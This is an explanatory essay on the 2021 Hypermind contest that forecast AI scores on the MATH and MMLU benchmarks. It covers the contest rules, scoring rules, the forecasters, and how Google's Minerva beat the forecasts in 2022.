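# The 2021 Hypermind forecasts of AI progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and how they turned out

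## How the contest worked and what the two benchmarks test

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine learning research group at UC Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on several benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On the two best-known benchmarks, AI progress was much faster than forecast. By the first date, the top score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%. The top score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%.

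A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Steinhardt co-authored the papers that introduced MATH and MMLU. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, an invited talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, Steinhardt (2022) discussed what people should and should not conclude from the missed forecast on MATH.

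### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high school mathematics competitions, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. Of these, 7,500 are for training and 5,000 for testing, and all have worked solutions. They cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem is rated for difficulty from 1 to 5 within its subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may well be easier than a level 5 problem in precalculus. Early questions from the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME questions are often level 5.

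Here is an invented problem similar to those in MATH. If you roll two fair dice, what is the probability that the product of the two numbers is a multiple of 6? Of the 36 possible rolls, 11 contain a 6 and four more pair a 3 with a 2 or a 4, so the probability is 15/36, or 5/12. The arithmetic is easy, but no standard formula gives the answer directly, and someone who forgets the rolls without a 6 will get it wrong. Most MATH problems likewise require the solver to find an approach before calculating anything.

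A model has to write out the fraction itself, with no options to choose from. Hendrycks and colleagues put each final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, so that a program can find the answer and compare it with the reference answer. The program ignores spaces, accepts answers without units and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Otherwise the match must be exact, and the working earns no credit, so a sound derivation with a slip in its last line scores zero. Because the program checks only the final answer, faulty reasoning can also be marked correct. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, found the correct minimum value in one algebra problem through a string of false inequalities.

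For the human comparison, the team drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave them to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. The lowest scorer, a computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics, got 8 right (40%). The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who got 18 (90%) had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost marks only through small arithmetic errors.

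These figures are rough, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 problems, each answer moves a score by five percentage points, and the standard error on the 40% figure is about 11 points. The time limit of three minutes per problem also matters, because the team put expert performance at 100% in principle, given enough time. The six students, all at good universities, don't represent the public, most of whom would presumably score well below 40%. "Human level" on MATH can therefore mean anywhere from under 40% to 100%, depending on which people are tested and how long they get.

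Language models at the time scored far lower. The best one in the paper, a version of GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, got 6.9% overall, with around 15% on level 1 problems and around 4% on level 5.

### MMLU

The second benchmark, MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), tests breadth across 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, college chemistry, US foreign policy and professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Some fields appear at more than one level. For example, high school psychology draws on Advanced Placement material, while professional psychology draws on the exam for practicing psychologists. Every subject has at least 100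 test questions.

Here is an invented example in the style of the professional medicine questions. A man with a long history of heavy drinking arrives confused, unsteady on his feet and unable to move his eyes normally. Which deficiency is the most likely cause? (A) vitamin A, (B) thiamine, (C) vitamin C, (D) vitamin K. The answer is B, which someone who has studied medicine will recognize at once from the combination of symptoms. Others can do little except guess.

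In the original procedure, the model's input contains up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new question. Giving a model a few solved examples in its input, instead of training it further, is called few-shot prompting. Without writing any working, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer.

Blind guessing yields 25%, so scores effectively run from 25% to 100%. Suppose a model can answer a fraction $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest. Its score is then $k + 0.25(1-k)$, so a score $s$ corresponds to $k = (s - 0.25)/0.75$. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the paper, which by this crude estimate means it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing. Its scores varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy down to 26%,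 barely above chance, on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical ones that depend on calculation.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored 34.5%, so people without special training do little better than guessing. They estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam where one was available (about 87% for the medical licensing exam, for example) and "an educated guess" where it was not. This estimate combines the performance of different experts, with a strong medical candidate answering the medicine questions and a strong law candidate answering the law questions. No single person would come close to 89.8% across all 57 subjects, and the method is too rough to justify the decimal place. The estimate still gives a sense of where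 the top of the scale lies, and Steinhardt used 90% to approximate expert performance when he charted the forecasts.

### Questions, prizes and rules

Hypermind's contest, "Arising Intelligence", had six questions, each with separate forecasts for the four dates. Four questions concerned benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, the video recognition dataset Something Something v2, and CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, which measures how well a system classifies small images that an adversary has subtly altered to fool it. The other two concerned computing power: how the largest American machine learning experiments would compare in size with the largest Chinese ones, and how fast the computing power behind the largest experiments would grow.

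The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 for each of the six questions over four years. Prizes were larger for later years, rising from $3,000 for the 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average participant could earn around $80 per benchmark over four years, or $20 per forecast. If Hypermind divided the 2022 money evenly among the questions, the prize for the first MATH forecast was $500, or less than $10 per participant.

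Forecasters had to predict the state of the art, meaning the highest score on a benchmark reported by a given date for a model that met the rules. This record could only rise, and a single strong result was enough to raise it. A score counted if it appeared in a paper at a major machine learning conference or on the preprint server arXiv, or if an industry lab announced it through an official channel such as a blog post or press release. The model could stay private, and nobody had to replicate the result.

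On MATH, developers could train a model in any way that did not use the test set, including on the 7,500 training problems. The model could also use "scratch space" to write out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. In August 2021 this seemed a minor concession, because GPT-2's accuracy had fallen from 6.9% to 5.3% when Hendrycks and colleagues had it write a full solution first. They thought this was probably because an early mistake threw off the steps after it.

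The MMLU rule was stricter about training. An eligible model "must not have been specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset", according to *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a July 2022 question on Metaculus, a separate forecasting platform, that copied Hypermind's wording. This ruled out models trained on the benchmark's own questions, including those outside the test set. It allowed training on other exam questions and on web text, which contains much of the same knowledge.

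Forecasters are paid only after resolution, when the organizers fix the true answer. In doubtful cases, the organizers would defer to a public leaderboard for MMLU and to Steinhardt's expert judgment for MATH. Steinhardt was also the contest's sponsor and a co-author of the MATH benchmark, but the published score settles most cases without any judgment, which reduces the concern about his holding all three roles.

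The one real gap in the MATH question's wording was that it had no rule about calculators or computer code, which matter a lot for competition problems. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), a reader asked whether a score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code should count. Another commenter, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, answered that the questions assumed no calculator access. This commenter argued that many AIME problems become far easier if a computer can try a thousand options, and that both the real exams and the human comparison had forbidden calculators. The argument is sound given what MATH was meant to measure, but a forecaster in 2021 who read only the rules could reasonably have gone either way.

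The $30,000 Berkeley contest is sometimes confused with a larger AI forecasting tournament from the same period, which had a separate budget and separate results. Open Philanthropy recommended a $121,124 contract under which Hypermind would work with Metaculus on that tournament. Good Ventures dates the award to March 2021 (*Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*). The tournament covered hardware and supercomputing, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact, and had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

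### How a forecast earned money

Each participant submitted a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of probability over the possible scores. For example, a participant might think 13% the most likely score on MATH and give a 90% chance to the range from 8% to 22%, leaving 5% for anything lower and 5% for anything higher. The range from 8% to 22% is that person's 90% credible interval. If a forecaster has a realistic sense of the uncertainty, the actual score should fall outside such intervals about one time in ten.

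*Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021), a technical note from Hypermind, describes how the platform handled questions of this type. Each user sets the peak, standard deviation (how wide it is) and skew (how far it leans to one side) of a probability curve. In the Berkeley contest, Hypermind capped the width on some questions. Software then divides the range of possible values into a few hundred narrow bins, adds up the probability that all users have placed in each bin, and rescales the total to 100% to produce the crowd forecast. Servan-Schreiber and Balick then adjust this forecast using users' predictions of what the rest of the crowd will say.

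Adding curves in this way has a useful consequence. If forecaster $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and all count equally, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{crowd}} = \text{average of } \sigma_k^2 + \text{variance of the } \mu_k.$$

Disagreement widens the crowd forecast. If two people each give a forecast with a standard deviation of 3 points, one centered on a score of 10% and the other on 20%, their combined forecast has a standard deviation of almost 6 points. When everyone expects roughly the same score, the crowd forecast is only about as wide as the average individual forecast.

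Paying people for such curves takes some care. In *Scoring Rules*, a set of course notes on forecasting, Zhang and Ding show that paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened encourages them to exaggerate their confidence. If you believe that snow has a 60% chance and report a probability $x$, you can expect $0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$ points, which is highest at $x = 1$. Your best strategy is therefore to claim certainty, and the organizer doesn't learn that you had doubts.

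A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. With a *strictly* proper rule, any other report does worse on average. The standard example is the logarithmic rule, which gives a score of $\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecaster put on the outcome that occurred. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. In the snow example, the expected score is now $0.6 \ln x + 0.4 \ln(1-x)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $x = 0.6$.

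To see what this does to overconfidence, take two forecasters who divide next year's best score on some benchmark into three bands.

| Actual result | Cautious forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | gave it 70%, scores −0.36 | gave it 97%, scores −0.03 |
| 20% to 40% | gave it 20%, scores −1.61 | gave it 2%, scores −3.91 |
| Above 40% | gave it 10%, scores −2.30 | gave it 1%, scores −4.61 |

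If the result falls in the lowest band, the overconfident forecaster scores 0.33 higher than the cautious one. If it falls in either of the other two bands, the overconfident forecaster scores 2.30 lower, a gap seven times as large. If the cautious probabilities are correct, the cautious forecaster averages −0.80 and the overconfident one −1.26. The overconfident forecaster scores higher on average only if the result falls in the lowest band more than about 88% of the time.

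The same is true of smooth curves. Under the logarithmic rule, halving a bell curve's standard deviation from 10 points to 5 raises the score by 0.69 if the truth lands exactly on the peak and lowers it by 5.3 if the truth lands 20 points away. Other proper rules are less severe. Zhang and Ding also present Brier's quadratic rule, which penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Its worst possible score is −2, whereas the logarithmic rule has no minimum and is much more sensitive to small probabilities. The choice between the two rules matters most for outcomes that forecasters considered nearly impossible.

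All of this assumes that each person's payment depends only on that person's own score. But in a contest with a fixed prize pool, one participant's gain is another's loss. Witkowski, Freeman, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, study the extreme case, in which only the top scorer wins anything, and point out that forecasters can then often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. In the table's example, if both forecasters privately believe the cautious probabilities but one reports the overconfident ones, that person has the worse average score but still finishes first 70% of the time.

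Hypermind spread its prizes more widely than that, so the distortion was presumably milder, but it would still have pushed forecasters toward curves that were too narrow. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and published his predictions, complained that the fixed prize pool discouraged people from sharing their reasoning. He found very little discussion on the question pages, though he linked to his own reasoning in a comment each time he made a forecast.

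### Who the forecasters were

Accounts of the contest often call the participants superforecasters. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper did so on their blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, and Steinhardt wrote of "Hypermind superforecasters" in his review that year. The word originally referred to the top performers in a forecasting project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led in the 2010s. Steinhardt used it more loosely, for "a generalist forecaster with a strong prior track record". Even by that definition, the word probably doesn't fit the whole group.

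In 2021, Lifland believed anyone could enter, and for that reason he thought Steinhardt deferred too much to the crowd. Open entry matches how Hypermind usually worked. In a 2021 ActuIA interview, *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, Hypermind co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber said the company ran a free public market where the best predictors won prizes. It used that market to find talent for a separate panel of several hundred elite forecasters with long records, whose services it sold to clients. The interview concerned an earlier Hypermind contest on AI, which ran from February to April 2021 with €6,000 in prizes, and Servan-Schreiber said explicitly that anybody could sign up for that one.

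Hypermind's marketing makes the two groups easy to confuse. Its page *The collective intelligence of hundreds of champion forecasters* describes the prediction market itself as "populated by hundreds of vetted champion forecasters", though outsiders could also join it.

Some participants had good records. Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster. Lifland said he wasn't one in the strict sense, but acknowledged that people now use the term for anyone with a strong general track record. Another participant, commenting under Steinhardt's 2023 review, had learned GPT-4's results months before the public and so skipped the MMLU question in a different tournament. This participant thought Hypermind's traders were less informed than forecasters elsewhere, which is one insider's impression but is consistent with the contest's open entry and small prizes. The participants were probably a self-selected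 group of 60 to 70 people, some of them proven generalists, with no requirement to know much about machine learning.

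## August 2021: what the forecasters and others expected

When the contest opened, the record on MATH was still GPT-2's 6.9%. The crowd's central forecasts were for the record to rise to just over 50% by June 2025.

| Date | Score | Gain on previous row | Ratio to previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual) | 6.9% | | |
| June 2022 (forecast) | 12.7% | 6 points | 1.8 |
| June 2023 (forecast) | 21% | 8 points | 1.7 |
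| June 2024 (forecast) | 31% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| June 2025 (forecast) | 52% | 21 points | 1.7 |

Steinhardt described this as accelerating progress, which was true in percentage points, though the proportional growth was fairly steady. A forecaster could get close to all four numbers by assuming that the record would grow by about 70% a year, without any view on how models would improve at mathematics. It is hard to know whether people did this. Steinhardt wrote that he was "really curious how the forecasters are reasoning", and there was little about this in the sparse comments on the question pages.

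The forecasters were also quite confident. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% by June 2022. Their central forecast for June 2023 was 21%, so they had nearly ruled out progress running even one year ahead of their forecast. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was roughly what they expected for June 2025, so progress ran about three years ahead.

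On the two vision benchmarks, the crowd's forecasts for June 2022 were 73.0% for Something Something v2 and 70.4% for CIFAR-10 robust accuracy.

### Why 52% by 2025 looked bold

A model scoring 52% would have beaten the PhD student in the human comparison, and Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that even 40% would be impressive, and worried about what such a model would mean for cheating on homework. The main reason to doubt that models would score this high was that making them bigger had barely improved their results.

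The usual measure of a language model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. The team tested four sizes of GPT-2. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%. The next two, with 0.3 and 0.7 billion, scored 6.2% and 6.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. Making the model 15 times larger raised the score by 1.5 percentage points, or about 75 of the test's 5,000 problems.

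Hendrycks and colleagues extended this trend on the assumption that it was log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. Their paper gives only the result, but the smallest and largest models are enough to reproduce it. The slope between them is

$$\frac{6.9 - 5.4}{\log_{10}(1.5/0.1)} \approx 1.28 \text{ points per tenfold increase.}$$

Raising accuracy from 6.9% to 40% takes 33.1 points, or about 26 tenfold increases in parameters. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to roughly $10^{35}$, the number in the paper. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so the required model would be more than $10^{23}$ times bigger.

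Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical. They concluded that enlarging existing Transformers (the neural network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) would not be enough to master MATH any time soon, and that large gains would need new algorithms. If the same trend held, even the crowd's forecast of 12.7% for June 2022 would require a model of about 50 trillion parameters, 300 times the size of GPT-3. Anyone who accepted the trend and still forecast 12.7% was therefore expecting better methods.

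The arithmetic is right, but the exponent depends heavily on the assumed trend. If every tenfold increase in size instead multiplied the score by a constant factor, the same two models would imply about $4 \times 10^{17}$ parameters for 40%, which is smaller by 17 orders of magnitude (though still two million times the size of GPT-3). The four GPT-2 scores can't be used to choose between the two assumptions, because the curves differ by less than 0.05 percentage points over the range of sizes tested, while the sampling error on each score is around 0.3 points. The data therefore supported the claim that scaling up this particular recipe wouldn't work, but the specific figure of $10^{35}$ added little to that.

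Nobody had yet reported how a very large model would do on MATH if it saw worked solutions and then wrote out its own. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 5.2%, but the team had shown it eight example problems with just the final answers, because full solutions took up too much space, and had let it write only a short answer. The model that did worse when it wrote out its working was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which was less than a hundredth of the size.

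The same paper contained evidence that training data could substitute for size. Before training on MATH problems, the GPT-2 models were trained on AMPS, a 23-gigabyte collection that Hendrycks and colleagues built from about 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and 5 million computer-generated problems. The smallest GPT-2 then did about as well as a version of GPT-3 130 times its size that had trained on MATH but not AMPS. Neither version of GPT-3 had the extra mathematical training, so their low scores are weaker evidence against the value of size than they seem.

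Other results in the paper were more discouraging. A 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 given the entire reference solution except the final answer still got only about 40% of the answers right. In many of these cases the answer follows almost immediately from the last line, so the model was failing at a much easier task than solving the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues left open the possibility that writing out the steps would help once models were no longer confused by their own mistakes, but they didn't predict when that would be.

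Readers at the time mostly took away the pessimistic part. In *Import AI 240* (Clark, 2021), a March 2021 issue of an AI newsletter, Jack Clark called MATH "unbeatable" in the headline and introduced it as an area where "just scaling things up doesn't help". He opened by listing four earlier benchmarks that had fallen quickly, but presented MATH as the exception and wrote that "we're a long, long way from solving it".

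### Where MMLU started

For MMLU, the crowd's central forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%. Its forecasts for the three later dates appear in the published accounts only as points on charts, without stated numbers. Steinhardt plotted them in 2022, and a 2024 essay, *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, plotted the forecast for 2024 against the result.

How much progress 57.1% represented depends on the starting point, and different accounts use different ones.

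| Starting score | Where it comes from | Gain the crowd expected by June 2022 | Actual gain divided by expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9% | GPT-3, few-shot | 13.2 points | 1.8 |
| 48.9% | UnifiedQA | 8.2 points | 2.3 |
| 49.8% | Lifland's 2021 post | 7.3 points | 2.4 |
| 53.9% | GPT-3, fine-tuned | 3.2 points | 4.3 |

The last column uses the actual 2022 score of 67.5%. Depending on the starting point, the crowd expected anywhere from somewhat more than half of the progress that happened (with the lowest) to less than a quarter of it (with the highest).

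Planned Obsolescence starts from 44%, GPT-3's score when the benchmark came out in September 2020. By August 2021, UnifiedQA, a much smaller question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, had reached 48.9%. Its developers had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on older question-answering datasets, and Hendrycks and colleagues then tested it on MMLU without any additional training. UnifiedQA qualified for the contest, which excluded only models trained specifically on MMLU data.

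Lifland gave the state of the art as 49.8%. This is probably 48.9% with the last two digits swapped, since no model in the paper or on the leaderboard that Steinhardt later copied scored 49.8%. The difference is too small to matter much.

It is less clear whether the 53.9% score was eligible under the contest's rule. Steinhardt's copy of the leaderboard attributes it to a fine-tuned GPT-3 but doesn't describe the training data. The listed date is July 2020, before MMLU existed, so it must be the date of the model rather than the test. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models for their paper, they used UnifiedQA's training data and some of MMLU's own questions. If they trained GPT-3 the same way, the score was ineligible, but if they used only UnifiedQA's data, it was eligible and may well have been the true record.

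The best baseline seems to be 48.9%, because it is the highest score from a model that clearly met the rules. The crowd therefore expected a gain of about 8 points in ten months. Corrected for guessing as before, that is a rise from about 32% of questions answered without guessing to about 43%. This wasn't an especially timid forecast, since the leaderboard shows no eligible improvement between UnifiedQA's entry, dated October 2020, and the start of the contest.

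There were reasons to expect more, however. Size mattered on MMLU. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, while the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA showed that fine-tuning on other questions also helped. Developers could try a larger model, better training or both, without the kind of breakthrough that MATH seemed to need.

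Hendrycks and colleagues also opened the MMLU paper by describing how quickly models had caught up with humans on earlier benchmarks. Researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language tests, in 2018, and the top models passed the human score within a year. Researchers then built SuperGLUE, a harder replacement, and models had essentially reached human level about a year after its release. The team still thought MMLU was "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost", because it required specialist knowledge that people have to study to acquire.

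### The people who expected less than the crowd

Steinhardt was among those surprised by the crowd's optimism. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and called the forecast of more than 50% by 2025 "a big update for me". He wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a score above 50% and "super-impressed" by 80%. He noted that 80% by about 2028 would fit the crowd's trend, which "just seems wild to me". The MMLU forecast was also higher than he would have guessed.

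He didn't write down his own forecast before seeing the crowd's, so it can't be scored. But he had co-written the paper that said MATH would need new algorithms, and his reaction was consistent with that claim. Afterward he moved toward the crowd's view and said he expected more AI progress over the following four years than he had before.

Eli Lifland thought he had moved his forecasts too far. His forecasts were lower than the crowd's on all five questions about the speed of progress, with a large gap for MATH in 2025 and a smaller one for MMLU. He called MATH "an extremely challenging dataset".

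Lifland's objection to deferring to an open contest was fair, but it supported his conclusion less than he suggested. Not knowing how good the crowd was gave him a reason to put less weight on its forecast, but no reason to think the forecast was too high. He thought so mainly because the problems looked hard. As it turned out, deferring more would have improved his forecasts on both benchmarks.

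The crowd expected the computing power behind the largest experiments to keep doubling about every 3.5 months, close to the pace of recent years. Lifland doubted this because he thought companies would soon reach limits on what they could spend. Over four years, that pace would multiply computing power by more than 13,000, so his doubt was reasonable. It mattered less for MATH, because even if all the extra computing power had gone into a 13,000-fold increase in parameters, the log-linear trend in the MATH paper would have added only about 5 points.

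He also complained that Hypermind's software made his curves narrower than he wanted, and asked readers to look mostly at his medians. In his notes on MMLU, he wrote of the limit on standard deviation, "Why is the max SD so low???" However, his MATH forecast for 2022 was narrower than the software allowed. He later thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible tool.

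In his July 2022 review, Steinhardt presented a chart as Lifland's forecast for MATH in 2022 and said that the result was even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the crowd. Lifland replied that the chart was for a different question and posted the correct one. He added that it was "not really more flattering" and that his prediction had been "quite poor".

In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* (2022), Lifland named two mistakes that affected his forecasts for both benchmarks. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn so many of them to language models, and he had given too little weight to how quickly models usually master new language benchmarks. Evidence of that speed was already available in 2021, in the opening paragraph of the MMLU paper. Lifland also found a more general weakness in his Metaculus record. When he forecast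 numerical quantities, the true values fell in the far tails of his forecast distributions too often.

Lifland still finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 ranking, slightly above the middle. (Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, but the ranking may include people who answered only some of the questions or joined later.) The ranking also covered other questions, on which he could have done better. But because he expected less progress than the crowd on MATH and MMLU, he is very unlikely to have ranked that high if many of the others had predicted those results accurately.

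The most pessimistic numbers came from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. He chose the group for its track record and its interest in AI. Its members used Elicit, a tool that let them draw a distribution of any shape. The 50.3% that a model reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt didn't give a date for the forecast, but his comparison only makes sense if the group made it before the June 2022 result.

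This forecast isn't fully independent of Lifland's. His retrospective mentions that he was a member of Samotsvety, which had won the first two seasons of another forecasting competition. It is unclear whether he worked on the MATH forecast.

Samotsvety's forecast implies about a 25% chance that the record would pass 50.3% by 2026. The chance it gave to that happening by June 2025 can't have been higher, and was presumably lower, because a record can only rise. The Hypermind crowd thought the record was about as likely as not to pass 52% by June 2025. Hypermind's open contest, which paid an average of about $20 per forecast, therefore came closer to what happened than Samotsvety, a well-paid group with a strong track record that was free to choose its own distribution.

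## June 2022: the first results and how they came about

The first forecast date was 30 June 2022, and Steinhardt published the results in July.

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast | Result | Difference | Inside the 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

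If the intervals had been realistic and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The true chance was somewhat higher, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence against the forecast than the number of misses, because the crowd had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely and the result was about 50%.

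Yuhuai Wu, who worked on the model behind the MATH result, told users of the proof-checking software Lean that the model had scored 51% and that forecasters had expected that score in 2025 (Wu, 2022, *Minerva*).

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The model was Google's Minerva. Dyer and Gur-Ari explain in the company's announcement, *Minerva* (2022), that Google further trained an existing language model on technical writing, had it write out its reasoning, and used its most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

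The existing model was PaLM, which Google had introduced in April 2022. It came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Google made a Minerva model from each. The MATH scores the Minerva team reported show how much the further training and the voting added.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution per problem | Minerva, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
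| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

PaLM's scores support the MATH paper's claim that size alone would not be enough. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7.3 points, or about 4 points per tenfold increase in size. That is three times the rate for GPT-2, but PaLM would have needed ten more tenfold increases to reach 50% at that rate.

The further training made the biggest difference. Google collected 118 gigabytes of text, about half from scientific papers on arXiv and half from web pages containing mathematics. Developers had long trained models on web pages, but the programs that clean up such pages usually remove the code that displays formulas. The fraction $\frac{x^2}{y+1}$, for example, might become "x2y+1" or disappear, leaving the words of a derivation without the mathematics. Google's team wrote software that kept the formulas in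 their original typesetting code, which is also the notation that MATH uses.

With this training, the smallest Minerva scored 14.1%, above the 8.8% of a PaLM model almost 70 times its size. The MATH paper had reported a similar result on a smaller scale, in which extra mathematical training let a small GPT-2 match a much larger GPT-3. The smallest Minerva reached its score without the 7,500 MATH training problems that the contest allowed. When the team fine-tuned it on them, its score fell slightly, to about 13%, whereas the same fine-tuning raised the smallest PaLM from 1.5% to 5.6%.

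Minerva also wrote out its working, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Its input contained four MATH problems with full solutions, followed by the new problem, and it continued in the same style. Writing out the steps helps because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. To answer immediately, it must do the whole problem within that limit, but when it writes out steps, each one becomes part of the input for the next. For the earlier problem about two dice, it could first count the rolls that contain a 6, then count the other rolls that work, and finally add the two counts.

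In 2021, the same approach had made GPT-2 worse. The likely reason for the change is that longer solutions help only if a model rarely makes mistakes. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, a ten-step solution is right about 11% of the time. At 97% per step, it is right 74% of the time. PaLM was accurate enough to benefit, and Steinhardt estimated from a published chart that writing out the steps added about 40 points to its score on GSM8k, a set of grade school word problems. The rule allowing "scratch space" therefore mattered a great deal.

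### Why voting helps

The last ingredient was majority voting. Minerva generated up to 256 solutions per problem instead of one, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the solutions differed. The most frequent final answer counted as its answer. This raised the largest model's score by 16.7 points without any further training.

Voting helps because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while incorrect ones usually reach many different answers.

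| Problem | Chance that one solution is right | Chance of the most common wrong answer | Winner of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | Right answer |
| B | 40% | 10% | Right answer |
| C | 20% | 35% | Wrong answer |

With one solution per problem, the model scores 40% on average. With a vote among many solutions, it gets A and B right and C wrong, and scores 67%. On problem B, most of its solutions are wrong, but no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. Problem C could be the dice problem, if the model often leaves out the rolls without a 6 and answers 11/36. Voting would then make it get the problem wrong every time.

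The vote doesn't have to be very large. Suppose that the wrong answers to problem B are split evenly among six values, at 10% each. If ties are broken at random, the right answer wins 47% of the time with three solutions and more than 99% of the time with 64. Minerva's results on MATH followed the same pattern, with 64 solutions giving 97% of the accuracy that the team got from much larger votes. Voting also worked far better than choosing the solution the model gave the highest probability. With the 62-billion-parameter model, voting scored 42%, compared with about 24% for choosing the most probable solution.

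The contest's rules set no limit on the number of attempts, so voting was allowed. The rules did not cover the use of calculators or code, but this did not affect Minerva's score because it had no calculator and could not run code. Dyer and Gur-Ari report that about half of the mistakes they examined were calculation errors.

To check whether Minerva had seen the answers in training, the team took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved with the largest majorities and searched for them in the web pages it had trained on. They found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and it did about as well on the new versions. About 8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. If the 8% figure also held for the record score, about 4 of the 50.3 points would come from faulty reasoning.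 The team's marking was slightly more generous than the MATH paper's because it used algebra software to recognize equivalent answers, but this added only about a point.

None of these adjustments comes close to closing the 37.6-point gap. The forecast would have been too low even if Google could not have afforded an enormous model. The smallest Minerva, with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 25.4% with voting, which was twice the crowd's forecast for 2022 and above its forecast of 21% for 2023.

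### The record one day earlier

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the first forecast. SiliconANGLE's *Google researchers develop AI that can answer math questions* (2022) covered it that afternoon. Steinhardt understood the timing to be a coincidence. If Google had announced it a day later, the result might have been very different, depending on which other scores counted.

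| System | Score | Questions | Score public by 29 June 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.9% | Full test set | Yes |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | Full test set | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | 19.1% | Full test set | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | 25.5% | Sample of 90 | Yes |
| OpenAI's Codex, with its programs run | 81.1% | Sample of 90 | Yes |

PaLM had been public since April, but Google seems to have first reported its MATH score alongside Minerva's. The Minerva announcement still listed 6.9% as the best published result, which would have been odd if PaLM's 8.8% were already out. The 19.1% for text-davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, also comes from the Minerva team's tests. The contest counted only published scores, so neither score could have set the record on 29 June.

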